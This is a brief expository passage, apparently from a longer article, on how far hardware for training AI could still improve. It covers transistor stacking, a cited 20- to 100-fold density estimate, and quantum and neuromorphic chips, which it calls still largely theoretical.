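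A larger jump would probably need a more radical change, such as stacking layers of transistors. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu cite an estimate that transistor density could still rise 20- to 100-fold, depending on whether such stacking succeeds, but they leave it out of their own forecast. Quantum computers and neuromorphic chips, which imitate how brain cells signal, are further from use in training. In 2022, Lohn and Musser described both as still largely theoretical.
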